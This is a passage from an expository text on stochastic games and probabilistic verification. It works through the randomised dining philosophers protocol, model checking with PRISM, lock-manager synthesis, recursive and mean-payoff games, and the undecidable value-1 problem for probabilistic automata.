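Researchers had several reasons to ask for probability exactly 1. An ordinary program is correct if all its runs meet the requirement. The philosophers' protocol cannot meet that standard, because Plato and Aristotle could keep choosing different chopsticks forever. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis describe the usual replacement, which is that almost all runs meet the requirement even under the worst scheduler. This is as close to the old standard as randomisation allows, and it avoids having to justify a particular threshold such as 0.999. It also suits the problems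 for which people first used randomness in distributed systems. Pnueli and Zuck (1993), in *Probabilistic verification*, note that programmers often introduce randomness because no deterministic program can solve the problem. A program that can keep trying often succeeds with probability 1, so asking for this rules out few useful designs. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen still call the requirement quite common for randomised distributed algorithms.

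### How long the philosophers wait

The main objection to requiring probability 1 is that it sets no limit on how long anyone waits. Lehmann and Rabin partly answered this by assuming that a single action takes about a nanosecond, a philosopher acts about once a millisecond, a meal lasts about a second, and the whole system runs for hours. Each processor then performs many millions of actions, so in their view a statement about endless runs also applies to real systems.

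Whether that is good enough depends on the coin. With two philosophers, we can calculate the worst case. Let a be the largest expected number of further tosses when one philosopher is tossing and the other is waiting or checking, and let b be the corresponding maximum when both are returning.

In the first case, a fair coin picks the other philosopher's chopstick with probability 1/2, and then somebody eats without another toss. If it picks the free one, the scheduler does best to let both philosophers lift their chopsticks before either checks, and then to let both check before either puts his down. Hence

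a = 1 + b/2.

When both are returning, she lets one of them put his chopstick down and toss while the other still holds his. With probability 1/2 he chooses the same chopstick again, finds the other one still taken, and both are returning once more. Otherwise he waits for the chopstick in the other's hand. Its owner then has to put it down and toss, which is the first case. Hence

b = 1 + b/2 + a/2.

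The solution is a = 4 and b = 6. If both philosophers start out tossing, the first toss leads to the first case, so they need at most five tosses on average. The same calculation for a coin that lands left with probability p gives

1 + 1/(p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.99 this is about 102 tosses. If p is one in a billion, it is about a billion tosses, which take more than eleven days at a millisecond each. That is far longer than the few hours the system runs, although somebody still eats with probability 1.

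Even five tosses may take a long time, because fairness does not limit how long the scheduler can delay a philosopher's next step. The scheduler may wake a waiting philosopher a million times before waking the one whose chopstick he needs. A bound on time therefore needs an assumption about speed as well as about the coin. If the coin is fair and every philosopher who is trying to eat takes a step at least once per unit of time, then from any state in which somebody is hungry, somebody eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. The expected time until somebody eats is at most 63 units, however many philosophers there are.

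The proof divides the progress towards a meal into stages. For each stage, it shows that play moves from one set of states to the next within a certain time with at least a certain probability. Adding the times and multiplying the probabilities shows that a meal occurs within time 13 with probability at least 1/8. If an attempt fails, a new one can begin. The time limits come from the assumption about speed, but the 1/8 depends on the coin's probabilities, so a biased coin requires a new calculation.

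The constant bound depends on the assumption about speed, because it counts units of time in which every hungry philosopher moves. In a version of the protocol without fairness, a malicious scheduler can leave some of them idle for many steps, and some such schedulers make the expected number of steps at least exponential in the number of philosophers.

Before choosing the coin or the hardware, a designer can use the qualitative result to find out whether the protocol can get stuck. That result still holds if the coin wears or one processor slows down. To set a timeout, however, the designer needs the time bound and has to check that its assumptions hold. Neither result covers a philosopher dying with a chopstick in his hand, which would add a possible outcome.

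### A manager for program threads

The philosophers' program was fixed in advance, but software can also use the game to find a strategy for player 1. De Alfaro, Raman and colleagues did this in *Code Aware Resource Management* (2005) for the randomised embedded scheduler that Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen cite as an application of almost-sure winning.

An embedded program often consists of several concurrent threads that use locks to avoid interfering with each other. Suppose thread 1 takes lock a and then either b or c, depending on a condition, while thread 2 takes b and then a. If thread 1 holds a and needs b while thread 2 holds b and needs a, both are stuck. A lock manager that grants every free lock allows this deadlock. When thread 1 holds a, a manager that uses information about the code can avoid the deadlock by giving b to thread 2 only if thread 1 is on the branch that needs c.

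Player 1 is the manager, which decides when to grant a lock. The other side consists of the operating system, which chooses the next thread to run, and the threads, which choose their branches. The manager's goal is for every thread to either finish or keep making progress forever. If the other side could do anything, the manager would nearly always lose, for example because a thread could loop forever while holding a lock. De Alfaro, Raman and colleagues therefore make two fairness assumptions. A thread that is ready to run infinitely often runs infinitely often, and a thread that faces the same choice infinitely often takes each branch infinitely often. A random choice with fixed positive probabilities satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, whatever those probabilities are.

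The manager may also randomise, which lets it be fair with little memory. Suppose two threads repeatedly request the same lock at the same time. A deterministic manager without memory always gives the lock to the same thread, so the other starves, while a manager with memory can alternate between them. A manager that picks a thread at random each time needs no memory, and each thread gets the lock infinitely often with probability 1.

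The algorithm takes quadratic time. Its implementation, Cynthesis, reads a C program and writes the manager in C. On small programs with up to six threads, it took a few minutes. In a larger program, a network protocol for mobile robots, it found and prevented a subtle deadlock.

Although the threads run concurrently, the game is turn-based because the manager either grants a lock or hands over control. Almost-sure and limit-sure winning therefore coincide.

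### Graph search in model checkers

A model checker is a program that tests whether a model of a system meets a given requirement. PRISM does this for probabilistic systems, and PRISM-games, which He and Parker extended, does it for games. In a step called precomputation, PRISM first searches the model's graph for states where the probability of meeting the requirement is exactly 0 or 1. Only the remaining states need numerical computation.

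PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* applies this to Lehmann and Rabin's protocol, in which each philosopher has 12 local states. Under every fair scheduler, if somebody is hungry, somebody must eventually eat with probability 1. For every table size tested, precomputation alone determined whether the protocol meets this requirement, so the numerical algorithm never ran.

| Philosophers | States | Time for precomputation |
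|---|---|---|
| 3 | 956 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | about 8.7 billion | 0.29 seconds |
| 30 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 5.22 seconds |

No computer could list 6 × 10²⁹ states one by one, so PRISM stores them as a decision diagram, a compressed graph that exploits the model's regular structure. Building the diagram for 30 philosophers took about 45 minutes, far longer than the search. The version without fairness assumptions was harder to check. With ten philosophers, precomputation took 202 iterations and about 28 minutes, compared with six iterations for the original. These runs cover only the table sizes tested, whereas Lehmann and Rabin's proof covers every size.

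PRISM also computes the lowest probability that somebody eats within a given number of steps, and the longest expected wait. Only these two results depend on the coin's exact probabilities.

Graph search avoids errors that numerical methods make near 0 and 1. Value iteration might stop at 0.999999 without showing whether the true answer is 1. Rounding can also turn a value below 1 into 1. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a program would store 1 − 10⁻²⁰ as exactly 1 and wrongly report that the system never fails. They also cannot represent positive values much below 10⁻³²³. If the earlier ten-throw game had 200 throws, its value would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A program would round this to 0, but the search for positively winning states would still give the right answer.

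For games with simultaneous moves, a tool can do the same search with the algorithms for positive and limit-sure winning. Rounding errors can still affect the values strictly between 0 and 1.

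## Games where the exact probabilities decide who wins

The theorem on structurally equivalent games assumes that there are finitely many states, that player 1's only goal is to reach a target, and that both players see the current state. If any one of these assumptions fails, changing the probabilities can change who wins, even if the supports stay the same.

### Infinitely many states

The earlier random walk had an end on each side. Suppose instead that a walker moves on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … with no upper end. The walker steps down with probability x and up with probability 1 − x, and the target is 0. Neither player has a choice.

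Let h be the probability of reaching 0 from 1. From 2, the walker must first get down to 1 and then from 1 to 0, which has probability h². Looking one step ahead from 1 therefore gives

h = x + (1 − x)h².

The solutions are 1 and x/(1 − x), and h is the smaller of the two, because the probability of reaching 0 within t rounds is 0 for t = 0, never exceeds the smaller solution, and approaches a solution as t grows. So the walker reaches 0 with probability 1 exactly when x is at least 1/2.

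| Probability of a step down | Chance of reaching 0 from 1 | Chance of reaching 0 from 100 | Average rounds from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.961 | 0.018 | infinite |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The middle row has no counterpart in finite games, because the walker arrives with probability 1 but the expected time is infinite.

Positive winning does not depend on x, as long as x is above 0, because the walker steps straight down from k to 0 with probability xᵏ, which is then positive. For the same reason the walk has no confinement set, so the tests of the almost-sure algorithm would class every state as winning whatever x is, which is wrong for x below 1/2. The correctness proof needed a fixed r > 0 such that player 1 always has a probability of at least r of reaching the target in his next attempt, but here that probability shrinks towards 0 as the walker climbs.

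In *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2017) trace many differences between finite and infinite games to the fact that a finite game has a smallest positive value, whereas the positive values in an infinite game can come arbitrarily close to 0. Some results carry over to infinite games. They prove that in a turn-based game with countably many states, either player 1 can win almost surely or player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's probability of winning below 1, whatever player 1 does. But the supports may not determine which case holds.

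Not every infinite game depends on exact probabilities. In the lossy-channel games of Stan and colleagues, longer queues tend to lose more messages per round, so long queues tend to shrink, however small the probability of losing a single message. The walker, by contrast, has the same tendency to move up or down at every height, so the direction of that tendency matters.

### Recursive games

Programs with recursive procedures naturally produce such walks. Suppose a procedure returns at once with probability p and otherwise calls itself twice. The number of unfinished calls falls by one in the first case and rises by one in the second. With p = 0.49, the program runs forever about 4% of the time.

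Etessami and Yannakakis (2008), in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games*, add players who move simultaneously. Their games consist of finitely many procedures, each a finite game that can call the others or itself. Player 1 wants the first call to finish. The list of unfinished calls can grow without limit, so the game has infinitely many states. Etessami and Yannakakis concentrate on procedures with a single exit and find that the problem behaves differently at probability 0 than at probability 1.

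Whether the value is 0 depends only on the game's structure, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide it. The algorithm is the backward computation for positive winning with one extra rule: a call can finish with positive probability if the called procedure and the code after the call can each finish with positive probability.

Whether the value is 1 depends on the exact probabilities. Etessami and Yannakakis show that the question is at least as hard as comparing the value of a finite concurrent reachability game with a given number. The proof replaces the random choice in the procedure above with a finite game G:

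1. They first find the states of G with value 0 and count reaching one of them as a loss. Player 1 can then play nearly optimally in such a way that G ends with probability 1.
2. If player 1 reaches the target of G, the procedure returns.
3. If he loses, the procedure calls itself twice, and each call starts a new copy of G.

If G has value v below 1/2, the recursive game has value v/(1 − v), by the formula for the walk. If v is at least 1/2, the recursive game has value 1. For example, the earlier variant of Purgatory has value 2 − √2, or about 0.586, so its recursive game has value 1. Adding a random first step to G can turn any other threshold into 1/2.

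Asking whether a recursive game has value 1 can amount to asking a quantitative question about a finite game, so it is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. In late November, Elder (2026) still described finding a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem as a longstanding open problem in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*. In a finite game, by contrast, the limit-sure algorithm finds the states of value 1 in quadratic time.

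Etessami and Yannakakis decide whether the value is 1 in polynomial space, again using existential sentences about real numbers. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) lowers this bound to the counting hierarchy, as it does for finite games. Dependence on exact probabilities does not by itself make the question hard, since Etessami and Yannakakis answer it in polynomial time when only one player has choices. But if procedures can have several exits, no algorithm can decide in general whether player 1 can make the program finish with probability 1, even when player 2 has no choices.

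### Goals about averages

Now let the game be finite again, but give player 1 a numerical goal. Take two states, A and B, where each round in A pays 1 and each round in B pays 0. Play moves from A to B with probability a and from B to A with probability b, and otherwise stays where it is. A visit to A lasts 1/a rounds on average and a visit to B lasts 1/b, so with probability 1 the long-run average reward is

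(1/a) / (1/a + 1/b) = b/(a + b).

Suppose player 1 wins if the average is at least 1/2. With a = 0.010 and b = 0.011, the average is about 0.524, and he wins with probability 1. If we exchange the two numbers, the average is about 0.476, and he wins with probability 0. The supports are the same, and neither probability has changed by more than 0.001. In the endless walk, player 1 still won with positive probability after every change of x, but here a change can reduce his probability of winning to 0.

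If player 1 instead demands an average of 1, the highest possible in this chain, the answer again depends only on the supports. He gets it with probability 0 for all positive a and b, because play keeps returning to B. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove this independence from the exact probabilities for all finite concurrent games with rewards 0 and 1. Their algorithm for almost-sure winning checks only which states can follow which moves and which moves give reward 1. This algorithm and the one for positive winning both take quadratic time.

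The winning strategies are more complicated, as their variant of matching pennies shows. In each round both players choose heads or tails:

| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays heads | pays 1, and play continues | pays 0, and play continues |
| Player 1 plays tails | pays 0, and play continues | player 1 wins at once |

Winning at once moves play to a state that pays 1 forever. If player 1 plays tails with a small probability ε in every round, he gets an average of at least 1 − ε with probability 1. If player 2 plays tails infinitely often, he eventually matches her, and if she plays only heads from some round on, he loses a reward only when he plays tails.

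He needs infinite memory to get an average of exactly 1. Suppose his memory is finite and player 2 knows his strategy. She plays heads whenever he might play tails, and tails whenever he is certain to play heads. He then never wins at once. With finite memory he uses only finitely many different probabilities, so there is a smallest positive probability with which he plays tails. In every round he earns nothing with at least that probability, so his average stays below 1.

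A counting strategy avoids this by playing tails less and less often. In the strategy of Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, phase j lasts 2^(j²) rounds, starting from j = 0, so the first five phases last 1, 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 rounds. In each round of phase j, player 1 plays tails with probability 2⁻ʲ. The share of the rewards he loses by playing tails therefore tends to 0. If player 2 plays tails too rarely to affect the average, he still gets 1. If she plays it often enough to keep the average below 1, the phases are long enough that he eventually matches her with probability 1.

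If an average of 1 − ε is enough, the player can use a memoryless strategy. But even for almost-sure winning, its patience may have to be doubly exponential in the number of states, unlike when the goal is to reach a target.

Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove that, for thresholds strictly between the lowest and highest rewards, both almost-sure and positive winning are at least as hard as solving turn-based mean-payoff games without random transitions. This holds even in turn-based games whose only rewards are 0 and 1, because probabilities can replace other rewards. For instance, a reward of 3/4 has the same effect on the long-run average as a random reward that is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise.

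In 2014 this reduction was evidence that intermediate thresholds are hard, because nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* now gives one for mean-payoff games without random transitions, so the reduction is no longer evidence of hardness. The two-state chain shows that an algorithm for intermediate thresholds would still have to use the probabilities.

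### A player who cannot see the state

The third assumption matters even when the game has finitely many states, player 1 only wants to reach a target, and player 2 has no choices. The standard example is a probabilistic automaton, a finite machine that reads a sequence of letters and changes its state at random after each one. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) describes the letters as the moves of a blind controller. The controller is player 1 in a game where he learns nothing about the state, so his strategy is a list of moves fixed in advance.

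*Probabilistic Automata on Finite Words* (Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2010) studies whether such a player can make his probability of success as close to 1 as he likes. The following automaton, a version of the one in that paper, has five states (start, left, right, target and trap) and two moves, go and wait.

| State | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| start | left or right, with probability 1/2 each | start |
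| left | target | left with probability x, otherwise start |
| right | trap | right with probability 1 − x, otherwise start |

Once play reaches the target or the trap, it stays there. If player 1 could see the state, he would go from start and left, and wait in right until play returned to start. He would win with probability 1 for every x strictly between 0 and 1.

A blind player cannot tell left from right, but he may be able to make left more likely. Suppose he goes once and then waits n times. Play is then in left with probability xⁿ/2, in right with probability (1 − x)ⁿ/2, and otherwise back at start. If he goes again, play reaches the target from left and the trap from right, and from start the attempt begins afresh. If he repeats this block of moves for long enough, he therefore wins with a probability as close as he likes to

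xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ).

For x above 1/2, this tends to 1 as n grows, so the value is 1. For x of at most 1/2, waiting never makes left more likely than right, so each time he goes, he is at least as likely to send play to the trap as to the target. The value is then 1/2, and he gets it by going twice.

| x | Value | Waits per block to win with probability 0.99 | Average number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
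| 0.50 | 1/2 | impossible | |
| 0.51 | 1 | 115 | about 8 × 10³³ |
| 0.60 | 1 | 12 | about 912 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3 | about 2.7 |

The value jumps from 1/2 to 1 as soon as x exceeds 1/2, although the supports stay the same. So Chatterjee's bound on how much values can change also fails when player 1 cannot see the state. In the endless walk, by contrast, the chance of reaching 0 from any fixed starting point changes only gradually as x passes 1/2.

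### No algorithm for value 1

We can find the condition on x by hand for this automaton, but Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton, whether its value is 1. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) shows that the problem remains undecidable even for automata with only one random transition. According to *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014), it is complete for the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems. An algorithm therefore could not solve it even if it could check whether any given program halts.

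In 2015, Fijalkow and colleagues published an algorithm that can still recognise some automata of value 1. It works with graphs of possible transitions and ignores the probabilities. If it reports value 1, that answer is correct for every choice of the positive probabilities. It therefore cannot report value 1 for the automaton above, even if x is 0.9. Within a large class called leaktight automata, it recognises every automaton of value 1, so the supports alone determine whether the value is 1.

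*Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2017) considers automata for which only the supports are given, such as a model of a chip whose components fail with unknown probabilities. It shows that no algorithm can always determine from the supports whether the value is 1, even when they settle the question. Such an algorithm would have to answer yes when the value is 1 for all possible probabilities and no when it is 1 for none of them, but could give either answer in the remaining cases.

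The proof starts with an automaton whose random transitions are all fair coin tosses, and simulates each one by tossing a coin of unknown bias twice. Heads followed by tails counts as one outcome, tails followed by heads counts as the other, and two equal results mean another try. The two outcomes are equally likely as long as both tosses have the same bias. To ensure this, Fijalkow and colleagues send all the tosses through a single shared transition. Further checks stop player 1 from gaining by deviating from the simulation. The new automaton has value 1 for every choice of probabilities if the original has value 1, and for no choice otherwise. So whether these automata have value 1 depends only on the supports, but no algorithm can decide it.

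### Almost-sure winning with limited information

Almost-sure winning still depends only on the supports. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses this fact for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which a single player may have only partial information about the state. The player keeps a list of the states the game might be in. Their probabilities don't matter, because a strategy that wins with probability 1 on average over the listed states must win with probability 1 from each of them. There are only finitely many such lists, so almost-sure winning becomes a question about a finite graph.

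In the automaton above, the first list is {start}. After Player 1 goes once it is {left, right}, and after he waits it is {start, left, right}, which more waiting does not change. Both later lists contain right, so going again may lead to the trap, and waiting forever never reaches the target. Player 1 therefore cannot win almost surely for any x strictly between 0 and 1. He can win limit-surely for x above 1/2, whereas in a finite Markov decision process where he sees the state, the two ways of winning coincide.

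Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, extend the method to two players who each receive private signals instead of seeing the state. They prove that one of three things is true at the start of every such game:

- player 1 can win almost surely;
- player 2 can surely keep play away from the target;
- each player has a strategy that wins with positive probability.

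The algorithms use only the supports, which now include the signals that each player may receive. For positive winning, player 1 can again play all his moves at random, and the algorithm works with lists of the states that player 2 thinks are possible. It takes exponential time because there may be exponentially many lists. Deciding whether player 1 wins almost surely takes doubly exponential time, because player 2 may also have to keep track of what player 1 thinks is possible.
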